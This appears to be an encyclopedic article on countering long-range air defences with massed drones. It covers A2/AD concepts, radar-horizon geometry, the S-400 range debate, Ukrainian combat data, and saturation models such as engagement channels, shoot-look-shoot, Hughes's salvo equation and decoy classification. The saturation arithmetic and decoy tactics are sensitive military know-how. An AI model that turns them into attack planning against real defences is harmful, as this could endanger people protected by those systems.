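# Swarms and Mobile Distributed Fires Against Long-Range Air Defences

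## Anti-access, area denial and layered air defence

Anti-access and area denial (A2/AD) is a military term for keeping an opponent's forces out of a region and hampering any that get in. Long-range air defences, the missiles and radars that can threaten aircraft a few hundred kilometres away, are a large part of A2/AD because Western armed forces rely so heavily on aircraft. *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), from the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimates that up to 80 per cent of NATO firepower comes from the air. Some military analysts argue that large numbers of cheap, mobile and dispersed weapons, coordinated partly by software, could overwhelm such defences where a few expensive aircraft and missiles would fail. *Countering A2/AD with Swarming* (Gorrell, MacPhail and Rice, 2016), written by three majors at the US Air Force's staff college, made an early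 version of this argument. The argument depends first on what the defences do and how far they reach, and analysts have disagreed about the reach for a decade.

### Two terms and where they came from

The US Joint Operational Access Concept, the Pentagon's 2012 framework for fighting its way into contested regions, defines anti-access as actions and capabilities, usually long-range, that aim to prevent an opposing force from entering an operational area. It defines area denial as actions and capabilities, usually of shorter range, that aim to limit the force's freedom of action once it is inside. A ballistic missile aimed at the port where troops disembark is an anti-access weapon, and a minefield off the landing beach is an area-denial one. Anti-access can succeed without keeping a force out completely, and Cliff (2007), writing on China for the RAND Corporation, applied the term even when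 US forces merely had to operate from farther away than they would like.

Air defences can serve both anti-access and area denial. *Meeting the Anti-Access and Area-Denial Challenge* (Krepinevich, Watts and Work, 2003) listed them under area denial, since a country uses them to contest the sky over its own territory and troops, and *Coming to a Theater near You* (Lawrence, 2021) did the same. But a long-range battery near a border also covers the neighbours' airspace, where it can keep reinforcements from arriving, which is an anti-access role.

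The vocabulary grew out of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had let a US-led coalition build up its forces in the region for months and then lost quickly, and American analysts expected later opponents to try to prevent such a build-up. *Antiaccess Warfare as Strategy* (Tangredi, 2018) dates the word "antiaccess" to about 1991 and gives most of the credit for the joint acronym, A2/AD, to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the think tank behind the 2003 report. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, was running wargames on the problem in the early and mid-1990s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *First Rule Air Sea Battle*.

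The idea of anti-access included saturation from the start, but as a tactic for the denying side. In their 2003 report, Krepinevich and colleagues quote General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, warning in 1996 that saturation attacks by ballistic missiles on ports and airfields could make it extremely costly to bring American forces into a theatre. The analysts who now propose drone swarms want to use saturation against the denying side. The report also explains why long-range air defences matter so much to the other services' plans. Marines could not fly inland, and army brigades could not arrive on schedule, until the Air Force had dealt with the most modern surface-to-air missiles, probably within a day or two.

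Tangredi thinks the acronym A2/AD has done harm by drawing attention to weapons and away from strategy. In the historical cases he examined, the side practising anti-access rarely beat the stronger power in battle. The stronger power usually gave up because continuing no longer seemed worthwhile once something more important came up elsewhere, as when Xerxes left Greece fearing revolts in the Persian empire. By this reasoning, a defence can serve its purpose even if many attackers get through, so long as it makes entry slow and expensive.

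### From detection to interception

An integrated air defence system links radars, command posts and missile or gun units so that they can share information and protect one another. Most detection relies on radar, because cameras, heat sensors and microphones have shorter ranges. According to RUSI, a radar emits radio waves and measures the energy that objects reflect, which gives their position, while the change in frequency gives their speed and direction. Crews search large areas with longer wavelengths, which travel far for the power used but locate objects only roughly. When they detect something of interest, they direct a shorter wavelength at it, which takes more power and covers less sky but produces a track precise enough to aim by. Older radars had to turn the whole antenna to point the beam, but newer ones steer it electronically, and the most modern can track many objects while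 they continue searching.

To identify the target, computers then compare the reflection with a library of known objects, and the crew has to rule out friendly aircraft, drones and munitions before it fires. This is difficult. In the first days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian crews had orders to treat everything in the air as friendly, and Ukrainian drones and aircraft struck Russian columns. Later, crews who were isolated, exhausted or facing several threats at once shot down Russian aircraft and, on one occasion, a civilian airliner.

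During an engagement, the command post of an S-400, Russia's most modern long-range system in wide service, combines data from several search radars and passes the result to the batteries. Each battery has an engagement radar that tracks the target and a command vehicle that assigns a launcher to it. The ground radar may guide the interceptor all the way, or the interceptor may carry its own small radar, called an active seeker. The most capable missiles, which are also expensive, use both methods. They take occasional corrections from the ground for most of the flight, which saves speed and range, and switch on the seeker only near the target. The case for saturation rests largely on the limited number of interceptors a battery can guide at one time.

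All of this needs fast communications between vehicles that may be many kilometres apart. RUSI judges that a well-designed system survives the loss of one component, but that each loss opens gaps that can compound until the system no longer works as a whole.

### Layers that protect one another

No single air-defence weapon suits every target. A missile that can stop a ballistic missile could also hit a Shahed-136, the Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia fires in large numbers at Ukraine, but RUSI estimates that one such interceptor may cost as much as a hundred of the drones. A cannon is much cheaper to fire and may stop a cruise missile, but it cannot reach an aircraft at high altitude. Armed forces therefore field several kinds of weapon with overlapping coverage.

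Russia has taken layered air defence further than most countries. Its long-range layer consists of the S-300 family and the S-400, which threaten aircraft at great distances, including the tankers and radar planes that other aircraft depend on. These batteries also supply much of the shared picture of the sky. The medium-range layer is chiefly the Buk, a tracked system that can keep up with moving troops and has a range of tens of kilometres. The short-range layer includes shoulder-fired missiles and two vehicles, the Tor and the Pantsir, built to deal with cruise missiles, helicopters, drones and incoming bombs.

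A battery with a reach of hundreds of kilometres still needs short-range units to protect it. Designers built its missiles chiefly for aircraft and ballistic missiles, and low-flying cruise missiles and small drones are poor targets for them. Enough small targets together could also saturate the battery. The short-range units, which Russian and Western writers call "goalkeepers", stand beside the battery and engage whatever gets through the outer layers.

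Long-range and shorter-range air defences protect each other. Bronk and Watling (2025), in *Rebalancing European Joint Fires to Deter Russia*, describe how an aircraft or missile heading for a long-range battery must first get past the short- and medium-range units in front of it, while an aircraft hunting those forward units must operate within the long-range battery's reach. Attacking one layer at a time is therefore very difficult. The layers also share data, so a large radar well to the rear can send its picture to a Buk or Tor crew near the front. The crew can then track an approaching aircraft with its own radar off and switch it on only when the aircraft is close, which pilots call a pop-up threat.

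A radar reveals its position when it transmits. Its signal must travel to the target and back, while a listener only needs to receive the outward signal. According to RUSI, others can therefore detect a radar at about one and a half times the distance at which it can detect them. Some missiles home on these emissions, so a crew can protect its radar by switching it off, which removes the missile's guidance, and driving away from the last known position. According to Bronk and Watling, Russian target-acquisition radars typically move every few hours, and more often when commanders expect an attack, while commercial satellite companies take hours at best to deliver an image.

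Ukraine's AGM-88 HARMs, American missiles that home on radar signals, were effective for a short time in 2022. Russian crews then learned to pause their radar emissions when they detected a launch, and sometimes to relocate, while the more capable batteries shot some of the missiles down. But a radar can't guide interceptors while it is silent, so the missiles could still disrupt the defence. Military writers call this temporary loss of function suppression, as opposed to destruction, which removes the defence.

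### The radar horizon

A ground radar generally needs a clear line of sight to its target. The radio waves that air defences use travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a radar cannot detect anything below its horizon, however powerful it is.

The geometry is simple. Put an antenna at height *h* above a smooth sphere of radius *R*. The line of sight touches the surface at a distance *d*, and by Pythagoras *d*² + *R*² = (*R* + *h*)². Since *h* is tiny compared with *R*, this reduces to *d* ≈ √(2*Rh*). With the Earth's radius put in, *d* in kilometres is about 3.6 times the square root of *h* in metres. The target has a horizon of its own, and the two distances add up:

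greatest line of sight (km) ≈ 3.6 × (√radar height + √target height), with heights in metres.

For a radar antenna 16 metres above the ground, an aircraft at 10,000 metres comes over the horizon at about 370 kilometres, one at 2,500 metres at about 190 kilometres, and an object at 100 metres at only 50 kilometres. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which extends each distance by roughly 15 per cent. For the same antenna height, the Swedish defence research agency FOI calculated about 400 and 200 kilometres for the two higher cases, according to Difesa Online. Hills and trees shorten these distances, and the crew still needs time to identify the object and fire.

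Manufacturers usually quote a missile's maximum range against a favourable target, a large, unmanoeuvrable aircraft such as a tanker at medium or high altitude, according to RUSI's *Modern Russian and Chinese Integrated Air Defence Systems*. However, the same study notes that a battery receiving target data from elsewhere, for instance from a radar aircraft at high altitude, can fire a missile with an active seeker at a target far beyond its own horizon.

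A well-connected network can partly overcome the horizon limit on each ground radar, and Russian air defences have probably used one this way. RUSI's 2025 paper records that they shot down a Ukrainian aircraft at a range of 150 kilometres while it was flying below 50 feet (about 15 metres). By the formula above, a radar beside the launcher could not have detected it beyond about 30 kilometres, so the track very likely came from another sensor.

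### The "bubble" on the map

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, maps of the Baltic region began to show large circles centred on Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. The usual radius was 400 kilometres, the advertised range of the S-400. The area inside became known as an A2/AD bubble, and planners took it seriously. In 2017, War on the Rocks quoted Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, as saying that any allied aircraft, ships or troops moving from west to east would be highly vulnerable. The threat mattered even if many aircraft would survive, because losses might still exceed what governments would accept, and an alliance that cannot reinforce its Baltic members has trouble promising to defend them.

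In *Deconstructing A2AD* (2016), Admiral John Richardson, the US Navy's most senior officer, announced that the Navy would stop using the acronym on its own. His main complaint was that the term had no precise definition. Some people used it to mean an impenetrable zone, others a family of technologies, and others a strategy. He also objected that people treated "denial" as an accomplished fact when it is an aspiration, since a successful shot requires a long chain of events and an opponent can interrupt every link. Richardson wrote that the red arcs on the maps marked danger but also encouraged commanders to begin every plan from outside them, although the Navy could fight from within. He added that rivals trying to strike each other from farther away was not new, and that fixation on the problem distracted from whatever was coming next. The rest of the Pentagon kept using the term. Tangredi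 noted in a later column that Richardson had met resistance from the deputy secretary of defence, Bob Work, who had co-written the 2003 report and liked the term.

Richardson's argument was about habits of thought, while FOI's was about the missiles themselves. *Bursting the Bubble?*, FOI's 2019 report by Robert Dalsjö, Christofer Berglund and Michael Jonsson, concluded that the Russian bubble was "smaller than often thought, not impenetrable, and probably even burst-able", in the words of a summary reproduced by the military blogger coolbert (2019). According to DefenseMirror's *Russian S-400 Capability Overrated*, FOI put the S-400's actual range at 150 to 200 kilometres, and at as little as 20 against small targets flying close to the ground.

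Dalsjö explained the gap in an interview, Defense & Aerospace Report's *Swedish Defence Research Agency’s Dalsjö on Realities vs Hype About Russia’s Military* (2019). More than a decade after the S-400's introduction, its 400-kilometre missile was not yet operational. The batteries carried an older missile with a nominal range of 200 to 250 kilometres, which needed a ground radar to illuminate the target throughout and so could not engage targets below the radar's horizon. China had paid for the longer-range missile and, by Dalsjö's account, was told by Russia that the first batch had gone overboard in a storm in the English Channel, which he likened to a schoolboy's excuse. UNIAN's *Moscow's missile capabilities in Baltics not nearly as dangerous as they seem* excerpts an article in which the FOI researchers also argued that Russia gains from looking more threatening than it is.

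In *Russian A2/AD*, Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military, criticised both the range circles drawn on maps and the attempts to debunk them. He called the problem "not overrated, just poorly understood" and complained that analysts had borrowed the term A2/AD from the study of China, although it has very little application in Russian strategy.

Part of the disagreement over the range of air defences comes from not specifying the target. A circle of several hundred kilometres is a fair warning for a tanker at 10,000 metres, provided that the longest-ranged missile works. For a cruise missile or small drone close to the ground, it overstates the range by a factor of ten or more. Most of the cheap weapons proposed for swarms are small, and many fly low. Those flying low would spend most of their flight below the horizon of the long-range radars, and would often face short-range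 defences instead.

### Combat since 2022

FOI wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the war has given its critics considerable evidence. Bronk and Watling report that Russian air defences have shot down incoming munitions hundreds of times and have steadily improved, learning to engage several important classes of Western long-range weapon after Ukraine began using them. The clearest figures concern GMLRS, a satellite-guided artillery rocket that Ukraine first received in mid-2022. Using data from Ukraine's armed forces, RUSI puts the share of successful hits at close to 70 per cent in 2022, around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often close to 8 per cent in 2025. Even with Storm Shadow, a costly Anglo-French cruise missile, Russian defences often intercept more than half of those fired.

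The fall in rocket hit rates from 70 per cent to 8 probably overstates the interceptors' effectiveness somewhat, because Russia also jams satellite navigation on a large scale, as Bronk and Watling stress, and jammed rockets miss without being shot down. RUSI adds that good intelligence, electronic warfare and the right mix of weapons can raise hit rates again, but with fewer and slower attacks. Still, so large a fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that the defences' claimed capabilities were mostly exaggeration.

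Ukraine's experience gives both camps some support, because its aircraft can still enter the defended zone but cannot operate freely there. Pilots found that within 80 kilometres of the front they could survive only by flying low, and they stayed below about 250 feet, where the horizon protects them, as FOI said it would. Even so, Ukraine's air force now depends on weapons that it can release from a distance, and it still loses aircraft fairly regularly.

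The war has not tested the 400-kilometre claim either. RUSI reports that Russia has not used the 40N6, its longest-range missile, and has fired the older 48N6 sparingly. Russia is firing interceptors faster than it can make them, but these are overwhelmingly for short-range units such as the Pantsir and for obsolete systems. It is now trying to expand production of Pantsir missiles to close the gap.

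## How an air defence is saturated

An air defence is saturated when it faces more threats than it can engage with the time or interceptors it has. The number of cheap weapons needed to saturate it depends on how many targets the crew can engage at once, how long each engagement takes, how much warning the crew gets, how many interceptors it has and how often they hit. Simple arithmetic on these quantities gives a first estimate, and also shows why doubling an attack can do far more than double the damage.

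### Channels, time and interceptors

An engagement channel is the capacity to guide interceptors against one target at a time. A battery with six channels can engage six targets at once, but it cannot engage a seventh until a channel is free. The delay depends on how long the battery takes to assign a target, launch the interceptor, guide it to the target and check the result.

All this has to happen within a time window that opens when the crew can first fire at an incoming weapon and closes when the weapon is too near to stop. Dividing the window by the time per engagement gives the number of engagements that each channel can complete. Magazine depth, the number of interceptors the battery can fire before it must reload, sets a separate ceiling. So:

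shots available = the smaller of [channels × (time window ÷ time per engagement)] and [magazine depth]

The length of the window depends heavily on the attacking weapon's speed. Suppose a low-flying weapon comes over the radar horizon 15 kilometres away. At 250 metres per second, roughly the speed of a cruise missile, it arrives in one minute. A propeller-driven drone at 50 metres per second takes five minutes, so each channel can complete five times as many engagements. Slow drones are therefore more likely to use up a battery's interceptors than to fill its channels.

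### A worked case

A hypothetical battery has six channels and 32 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target (a kill probability of 0.8). It has a 60-second window to fire, and each engagement occupies a channel for 15 seconds. Each channel can therefore complete four engagements, giving the battery 24 shots in total. Because the magazine holds more than 24 interceptors, time is the limit.

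If the crew fires once at each target, the average number of leakers, the weapons that get past the defence, is:

expected leakers = arrivals − kill probability × targets engaged

Twenty drones arriving together leave an average of 20 − 0.8 × 20 = 4 leakers. Forty leave 40 − 0.8 × 24 = 20.8, because the crew can fire at only 24 of them. Doubling the attack therefore increases the leakers about fivefold. Each drone up to the 24th adds an average of 0.2 leakers, and each one after that adds 1.

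If the same forty drones arrive over 120 seconds, the channels could complete 48 engagements, but the battery has only 32 interceptors, so 40 − 0.8 × 32 = 14.4 drones get through. This is fewer than in the simultaneous attack, which left the crew with eight unfired interceptors. But the magazine is now empty, and the battery cannot intercept anything that follows until the crew reloads.

Which improvement would help the defender depends on what is running out. The table gives the expected number of leakers for simultaneous attacks, still assuming one shot per target.

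| Defence | 20 drones | 40 drones |
|---|---|---|
| The original battery | 4 | 20.8 |
| Kill probability raised to 0.9 | 2 | 18.4 |
| 64 interceptors instead of 32 | 4 | 20.8 |
| 12 channels instead of 6 | 4 | 14.4 |
| 12 channels and 64 interceptors | 4 | 8 |

Better interceptors halve the leakers in the small attack but make little difference in the large one. A bigger magazine alone doesn't help in either attack, because the crew has no time to fire the extra interceptors.

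The formula assumes that the crew never fires twice at one drone while ignoring another. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proved that spreading shots evenly is the best policy when all the interceptors leave in a single salvo. If each shot has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, the first shot at a drone adds 0.8 to the expected number of kills. A second fired at the same moment adds only 0.16, because the first will probably destroy the drone anyway. Hong compared even spreading with random assignment, which is roughly what happens when launchers cannot communicate. With 18 interceptors, 20 threats and a kill probability of 0.9, an average of 19.0 per cent of the threats got through under even spreading and 43.7 per cent under random assignment.

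By Hong's formulas, if the hypothetical battery fired all 24 shots at random, 7.5 of twenty drones would get through on average, compared with 3.4 if it spread its shots evenly. With forty drones, the figures are 24.6 and 20.8. Poor coordination more than doubles the number of drones that get through in the smaller attack but adds less than a fifth in the larger one, because the crew is less likely to pick the same drone twice when there are more to choose from.

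Averages can mislead when a single hit is enough. With one shot per target, the chance that the invented battery stops all twenty drones is 0.8 to the power of twenty, or about 1 per cent. Fourteen drones, far too few to saturate the battery, have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, used the stricter test of the probability that nothing gets through, because he was concerned with nuclear, chemical and biological warheads. To have an even chance of stopping all of twenty warheads, a defence must destroy each one with a probability of nearly 0.97. The number of weapons needed therefore depends on how many hits the target can take as well as on the defence.

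### Second shots

In practice, a crew with enough time will fire, check the result, and fire again only if the target has survived, which is called shoot-look-shoot. *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, by Atkinson and Kress, was prompted by the recent attacks on Israel, Ukraine and Red Sea shipping and models this practice for threats that arrive one after another. If each interceptor has a kill probability of *p* and the crew is prepared to fire up to *N* interceptors at one threat, the threat gets through with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Checking between shots changes how many interceptors the crew uses, but not this probability.

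If each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8, firing two together at a threat leaves a 4 per cent chance that it gets through. Firing one, checking the result, and firing the second only if the first misses leaves the same 4 per cent chance but uses an average of 1.2 interceptors, because the second is needed only one time in five. A magazine of 32 interceptors would last for 16 threats under the first policy and about 27 under the second.

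The saving takes time, and a large attack leaves less of it. When the invented battery faces twenty simultaneous drones, the crew engages eighteen in its first three rounds of six shots. In the fourth it engages the last two and has four shots left for survivors from the earlier rounds, which number 3.6 on average. These second shots reduce the expected number of leakers from 4 to about 1.5. Against forty drones there are no spare shots. Firing at a survivor instead of a fresh drone has the same 0.8 chance of success, so the expected number of leakers stays at 20.8. A growing attack therefore weakens the defence well before any drones go unengaged, because it first uses up the second shots.

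Checking whether a shot worked is also harder than the simplest version of the model implies. Atkinson and Kress assume that a crew can always tell whether an interceptor has destroyed its target, which they consider reasonable for a physical collision, but they do not assume this for "soft" measures such as jamming. A jammed drone may fly on for a while before it visibly leaves its course, and the crew may keep firing interceptors at it when it is no longer a danger. A crew that cannot wait for the result can fire twice before looking. According to *Shoot-Shoot-Look for an Air Defense System*, an algorithm that allocates the second shots well can raise the defended target's chance of survival, or give the same protection with fewer interceptors.

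### Hughes's salvo equation

The best-known equation for missile saturation comes from naval warfare. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, wanted a model of ships that fire missiles in bursts, since the older equations for gun battles assumed continuous fire. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) set out the model in full, and *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995) is the journal version. According to Wills (2022), the model has since become a standard way to understand combat with cruise missiles.

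Two forces, A and B, each fire one salvo:

Δ*B* = (α*A* − *b*₃*B*) ÷ *b*₁

Δ*A* = (β*B* − *a*₃*A*) ÷ *a*₁

*A* and *B* are the numbers of ships, or other units, on each side. Each unit of A fires α well-aimed missiles, and each unit of B fires β. Each unit of B can destroy *b*₃ incoming missiles, and each unit of A can destroy *a*₃. It takes *b*₁ hits to put a unit of B out of action, and *a*₁ for a unit of A. Δ*B* and Δ*A* are the numbers of units that B and A lose. If the defence can destroy more missiles than arrive, the calculated loss is negative and counts as zero.

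For drones attacking a battery that cannot reach their launchers, only the first equation matters. The bracketed term is the number of leakers, and dividing it by *b*₁ accounts for how many hits the target can absorb, which the worked case left out. Hughes treats the defence as perfect until it is saturated, after which every remaining well-aimed missile hits. This gives the invented battery a kill probability of 1, so none of twenty drones would get through, but sixteen of forty would. The equation overstates the defence's performance against small attacks.

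Its results also change sharply near the point of saturation, so small errors in the inputs can decide the outcome. Cowden, in *Distributed Maritime Operations*, imagined two fleets of six identical ships. Each ship fires eight missiles and can defeat six, and 2.64 hits put it out of action. Each fleet then faces 48 missiles and defeats 36. The remaining twelve can disable 4.55 ships. If every ship can decoy one more missile, the damage falls by half. If each attacking ship instead fires one more missile, the damage rises to 6.8 ships, more than the fleet has.

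Hughes saw this instability as both a finding about missile warfare and a reason to distrust detailed forecasts. He cited a thesis by Thomas Beall, a naval lieutenant who tested simple combat equations, including one for salvo fire, against fourteen battles of the two world wars. The equations reproduced the battles fairly well once Beall entered which ships had fired, when, at what, and how often they had hit. Hughes concluded that no model, however complex, could have predicted the results without those facts. Another naval lieutenant, Jeffrey Cares, compared the missile equation with 275 battles in a computer wargame. The wargame results differed from the equation's mainly because of overkill, ships firing at the same target, and hits falling unevenly across the targets.

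Hughes concluded that numbers were the most consistently valuable attribute of a force. If one side has twice as many ships, each ship on the other side needs twice the striking power, defensive power and staying power for the two forces to be equal. This result supports having many launchers more directly than having many drones, because Hughes was counting ships, and a one-way attack drone is a munition. In his equation it belongs to α, the missiles that each unit fires. Doubling the drones per launcher only doubles the salvo, while doubling the launchers also gives the opponent twice as many units to find and put out of action.

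### More than one site

Unlike the invented battery, real long-range batteries seldom stand alone. If a second identical battery can reach the same forty drones, the two have 48 shots between them, enough to engage every drone, and leakers fall from 20.8 to 8. This depends on each crew knowing which drones the other is firing at. If both fired at the same 24 drones at the same time, they would destroy about 23 and let 17 through.

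A short-range unit beside the battery would engage only the leakers. With twelve shots and the same kill probability, it would reduce the 4 leakers from the twenty-drone attack to 0.8. It would reduce the 20.8 leakers from the forty-drone attack only to 11.2, because it too would be saturated. The effects of the layers multiply against a small attack because each layer stops a fixed share of the drones that reach it, but once the layers are saturated, their kills only add.

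Cowden's fleets show what happens when defenders cannot support each other. He split one fleet of six ships into two groups of three and let the entire other fleet attack one group alone. The three ships could defeat 18 of the 48 incoming missiles, whereas all six together could have defeated 36. The remaining 30 missiles were enough to disable 11.36 ships. The isolated group's own 24 missiles did no damage, since the six opposing ships could defeat 36. If both groups could coordinate their fire, however, they did as much damage as a concentrated fleet. An attack that arrives in pieces smaller than the defence's capacity may therefore achieve very little, which is why much of the debate about drones concerns their coordination.

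### Decoys and mistaken identity

A decoy is an object that looks enough like a weapon to attract fire or attention. Suppose that half of the forty simultaneous drones, all armed in the earlier example, are decoys that the crew cannot tell from armed drones. On average, twelve of the crew's 24 shots go to armed drones and destroy 9.6 of the twenty, so 10.4 get through. Without the decoys, an average of 4 of the twenty armed drones would have got through, or fewer if the crew took second shots. Arming the decoys would have raised the number getting through to 20.8, so decoys make sense for the attacker only if they cost much less than armed drones.

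Few decoys are perfect, and Wilkening's model allows for partial recognition. He wrote about ballistic missile warheads, but the counting works for any weapon:

apparent threats = (*P*₁ × armed weapons) + (*P*₂ × decoys)

*P*₁ is the probability that the defence correctly classifies an armed weapon as armed, and *P*₂ is the probability that it mistakes a decoy for an armed weapon. If the crew recognises three quarters of the decoys but also dismisses a tenth of the armed drones, it sees 0.9 × 20 + 0.25 × 20 = 23 apparent threats, which its 24 shots can cover. Nobody fires at the two armed drones it dismissed, which Wilkening calls a "free ride". Of the eighteen it engages, 3.6 survive, so 5.6 armed drones get through, compared with 10.4 when the crew could not tell armed drones from decoys.

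A crew that demands stronger evidence before it fires wastes fewer interceptors on decoys but dismisses more real weapons. Wilkening expected defenders who know little about an opponent's decoys to lean towards firing, which makes the decoys more effective at using up interceptors.

Defenders can also use decoys, and Hughes added terms for two kinds to his equation. One kind draws missiles away before the defence has to shoot at them, which saves interceptors. The other diverts missiles that have survived the interceptors. He also multiplied defensive power by a readiness factor between 0 and 1, since a surprised or confused crew may fire few of the shots it could in theory.

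### Failures that affect every shot

Multiplying the probabilities for successive shots is valid only if the shots are independent, so that one miss does not make the next more likely. The value of a second shot depends on this assumption, as does any estimate of the chance that nothing gets through. The figures of 4 and 20.8 leakers in the worked case do not depend on it, because averages add up whether or not the shots are linked, provided that 0.8 is the true average.

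Wilkening separated the failures of individual interceptors from what engineers call common-mode failures, which affect every shot at a target. If the radar never tracks a drone, or the command system fails to pass on the track, a second and third interceptor cannot help. With *T* for the probability that tracking, classification and command all work, *k* for the kill probability of one shot when they do, and *n* for the number of shots, the probability of destroying the target is:

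*T* × [1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ]

With *T* at 0.9 and *k* at 0.8, one shot succeeds 72 per cent of the time, two shots 86 per cent and three 89 per cent. Firing more interceptors cannot raise the success rate above 90 per cent.

A heavy attack may also lower the kill probability. Wilkening points out that a fire-control radar may be unable to track and communicate with many interceptors at once, and that this gets worse when many targets enter its view together. If the invented battery's kill probability fell from 0.8 to 0.6 when every channel was busy, 25.6 of the forty drones would get through. The sharp corner at the 24th drone would become a curve that starts to rise earlier.

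The starting kill probability is uncertain too. Designers of the missile defences planned in the late 1990s apparently expected 0.80 to 0.85. For the Patriot interceptors fired at Iraqi missiles in 1991, Wilkening gives 0.09 to 0.25, and possibly less. The Iraqi missiles were badly built, and they broke up and swerved by accident in ways nobody had planned for. At a kill probability of 0.25, fifteen drones from the twenty-drone attack would get through even though the battery was nowhere near saturated. An attacker who sees many weapons get through can't tell whether the defence was saturated or its interceptors were poor without knowing how many targets the crew engaged.

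### Simulated engagements

Recent models simulate vehicles that move, search and destroy one another, instead of using fixed numbers of channels and shots. Most have drones on both sides, so they represent a missile battery only roughly, but they can test assumptions that the simple formulas don't.

*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) comes closest to the channel calculation. Six defending drones protect a cylindrical zone against ten slower attackers, and a defender can pursue another attacker after catching one. A central computer reassigns the defenders at regular intervals, and the number of pursuits in an interval cannot exceed the number of defenders or surviving attackers, whichever is smaller. While attackers outnumber defenders, the defence therefore removes them at a roughly constant rate however many there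 are, as a battery does when all its channels are in use.

Pandey and Muniraj ran the simulation 5,000 times with perfect sensing and 5,000 times with sensors that became less reliable with distance and noise. With the same number of attackers, the defenders intercepted 99.9 per cent in the first case and 85.6 per cent in the second, so the share reaching the zone rose from about one in a thousand to one in seven. A battery can therefore fall well short of its nominal capacity when its crew sees the attack late or only in part. The simulated defenders were also at least three times as fast as the attackers, which is a generous assumption.

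*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) models a battle in which both sides carry weapons. Between 50 and 100 attackers fly towards a protected site and try to go around 30 to 400 defenders, which head for the middle of the attacking group. Clark and colleagues varied weapon range and rate of fire and looked for a formula that fitted all the results. In this model, the number of defenders needed depended more on the number of attackers than on rate of fire. It grew in proportion to the number of attackers, but only as the 0.6 power of the attackers' rate of fire relative to the defenders', so doubling that ratio raised the requirement by about half.

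Clark and colleagues also found a threshold that was not written into the rules. When the defenders' weapon range fell below a certain distance, the attacking swarm behaved as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. This is probably because attackers steer away from defenders at a set distance, so defenders with a shorter weapon range rarely get a shot. Evasion matters even when the attackers have no advantage in weapons. In one run with forty identical drones on each side, the attackers spread out, flew around the defenders, then destroyed all of them and the site.

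In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), a related group, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, tested how far such results depend on the way losses are modelled. They had a computer choose the best flight paths for the defenders under three methods. The simplest tracks each drone's probability of survival but leaves every drone in the simulation. Attackers therefore keep avoiding defenders that are almost certainly dead, and the computer's chosen flight paths use those defenders as a fence. They call this "ghost herding". The other two methods reduce a drone's influence as its chance of survival falls, or remove the drone once that chance falls to 50 per cent.

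The three methods were checked against 200 random simulations of 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders, in which drones were removed once destroyed. The two methods that accounted for losses came close to the simulated results, while the simplest greatly overestimated the site's chance of survival. The methods were then used to estimate how many defenders would be needed to stop fifty attackers whose weapons had a 10 per cent longer range. The simplest gave 21, and the other two gave 52 and 65. When the defenders had the longer range, the other two gave 37 and 30, while the simplest still gave 21.

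The fitted formula from Clark and colleagues gives about 83 defenders against fifty attackers when both sides have equal weapons, which is higher than any of these figures. Their defenders follow simple rules instead of optimised paths, which probably explains part of the difference, though the two models also differ in other ways. Neither team calibrated its model against real drones, and Walton and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as force requirements. The estimates are good evidence that capacity has a threshold, but they range from 21 to 83 defenders for the same fifty attackers, too widely to locate it with confidence.

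### Crews that choose and plan

In the worked case, the crew fires at whatever it can, regardless of where each drone is going. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) instead uses a learning algorithm to decide at each moment which drone each weapon should engage, with the aim of reducing total damage. The choice matters because the defenders have too few weapons to protect everything, and the weapons need time to turn and fire. The drones differ in explosive power and the protected zones differ in value, so ten drones that get through and hit empty ground may matter less than one that hits a radar.

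A battery can reduce the effect of saturation by choosing which drones to engage. If the crew of the invented battery could tell that only sixteen of the forty drones were heading for anything important, it could engage all sixteen and have eight shots left over. On average, no more than 3.2 of the sixteen would get through, although the attack as a whole would still saturate the battery. The gain depends on knowing where each drone is heading, which is easier in the simulation than it might be otherwise because the drones fly preset courses and never react to the defence.

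Planning before an attack can matter as much. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds. With four to twelve defending drones, the planned defence scored two to four times as high as a simpler baseline on the paper's measure of value protected. Adding defenders did not consistently widen the gap. The program took three to four minutes to compute a plan, and the invented battery has a 60-second window, so a crew would have to run it before the drones appeared.

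## What makes a group of drones a swarm

A swarm is a group of uncrewed systems that adjust to one another's actions while carrying out a shared task. Drones don't need to form a swarm to saturate an air defence, because the hypothetical battery cannot engage all forty drones at once, whether or not they exchange data. Communication can change where the surviving drones go, but planners can decide much of that before launch. The case for swarms therefore depends on how much a group gains by reacting in flight, and on whether any existing system can do so under attack.

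### Salvos, shared operators and swarms

People use "swarm" for three different arrangements. The simplest is a massed salvo, in which planners time many drones to arrive close together and each flies its own programmed route. In the second, one operator directs several drones at once while software handles the flying. In a true swarm, the drones respond to one another, so a change in one alters what the others do.

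If a salvo loses a drone on the way, the rest fly on unchanged. Drones controlled by a single operator also carry on until the operator notices the loss and sends new orders. In a swarm, software gives the missing drone's task to another member without waiting for a person. The number of operators does not distinguish a swarm from a salvo, since one person may launch a salvo or supervise a swarm.

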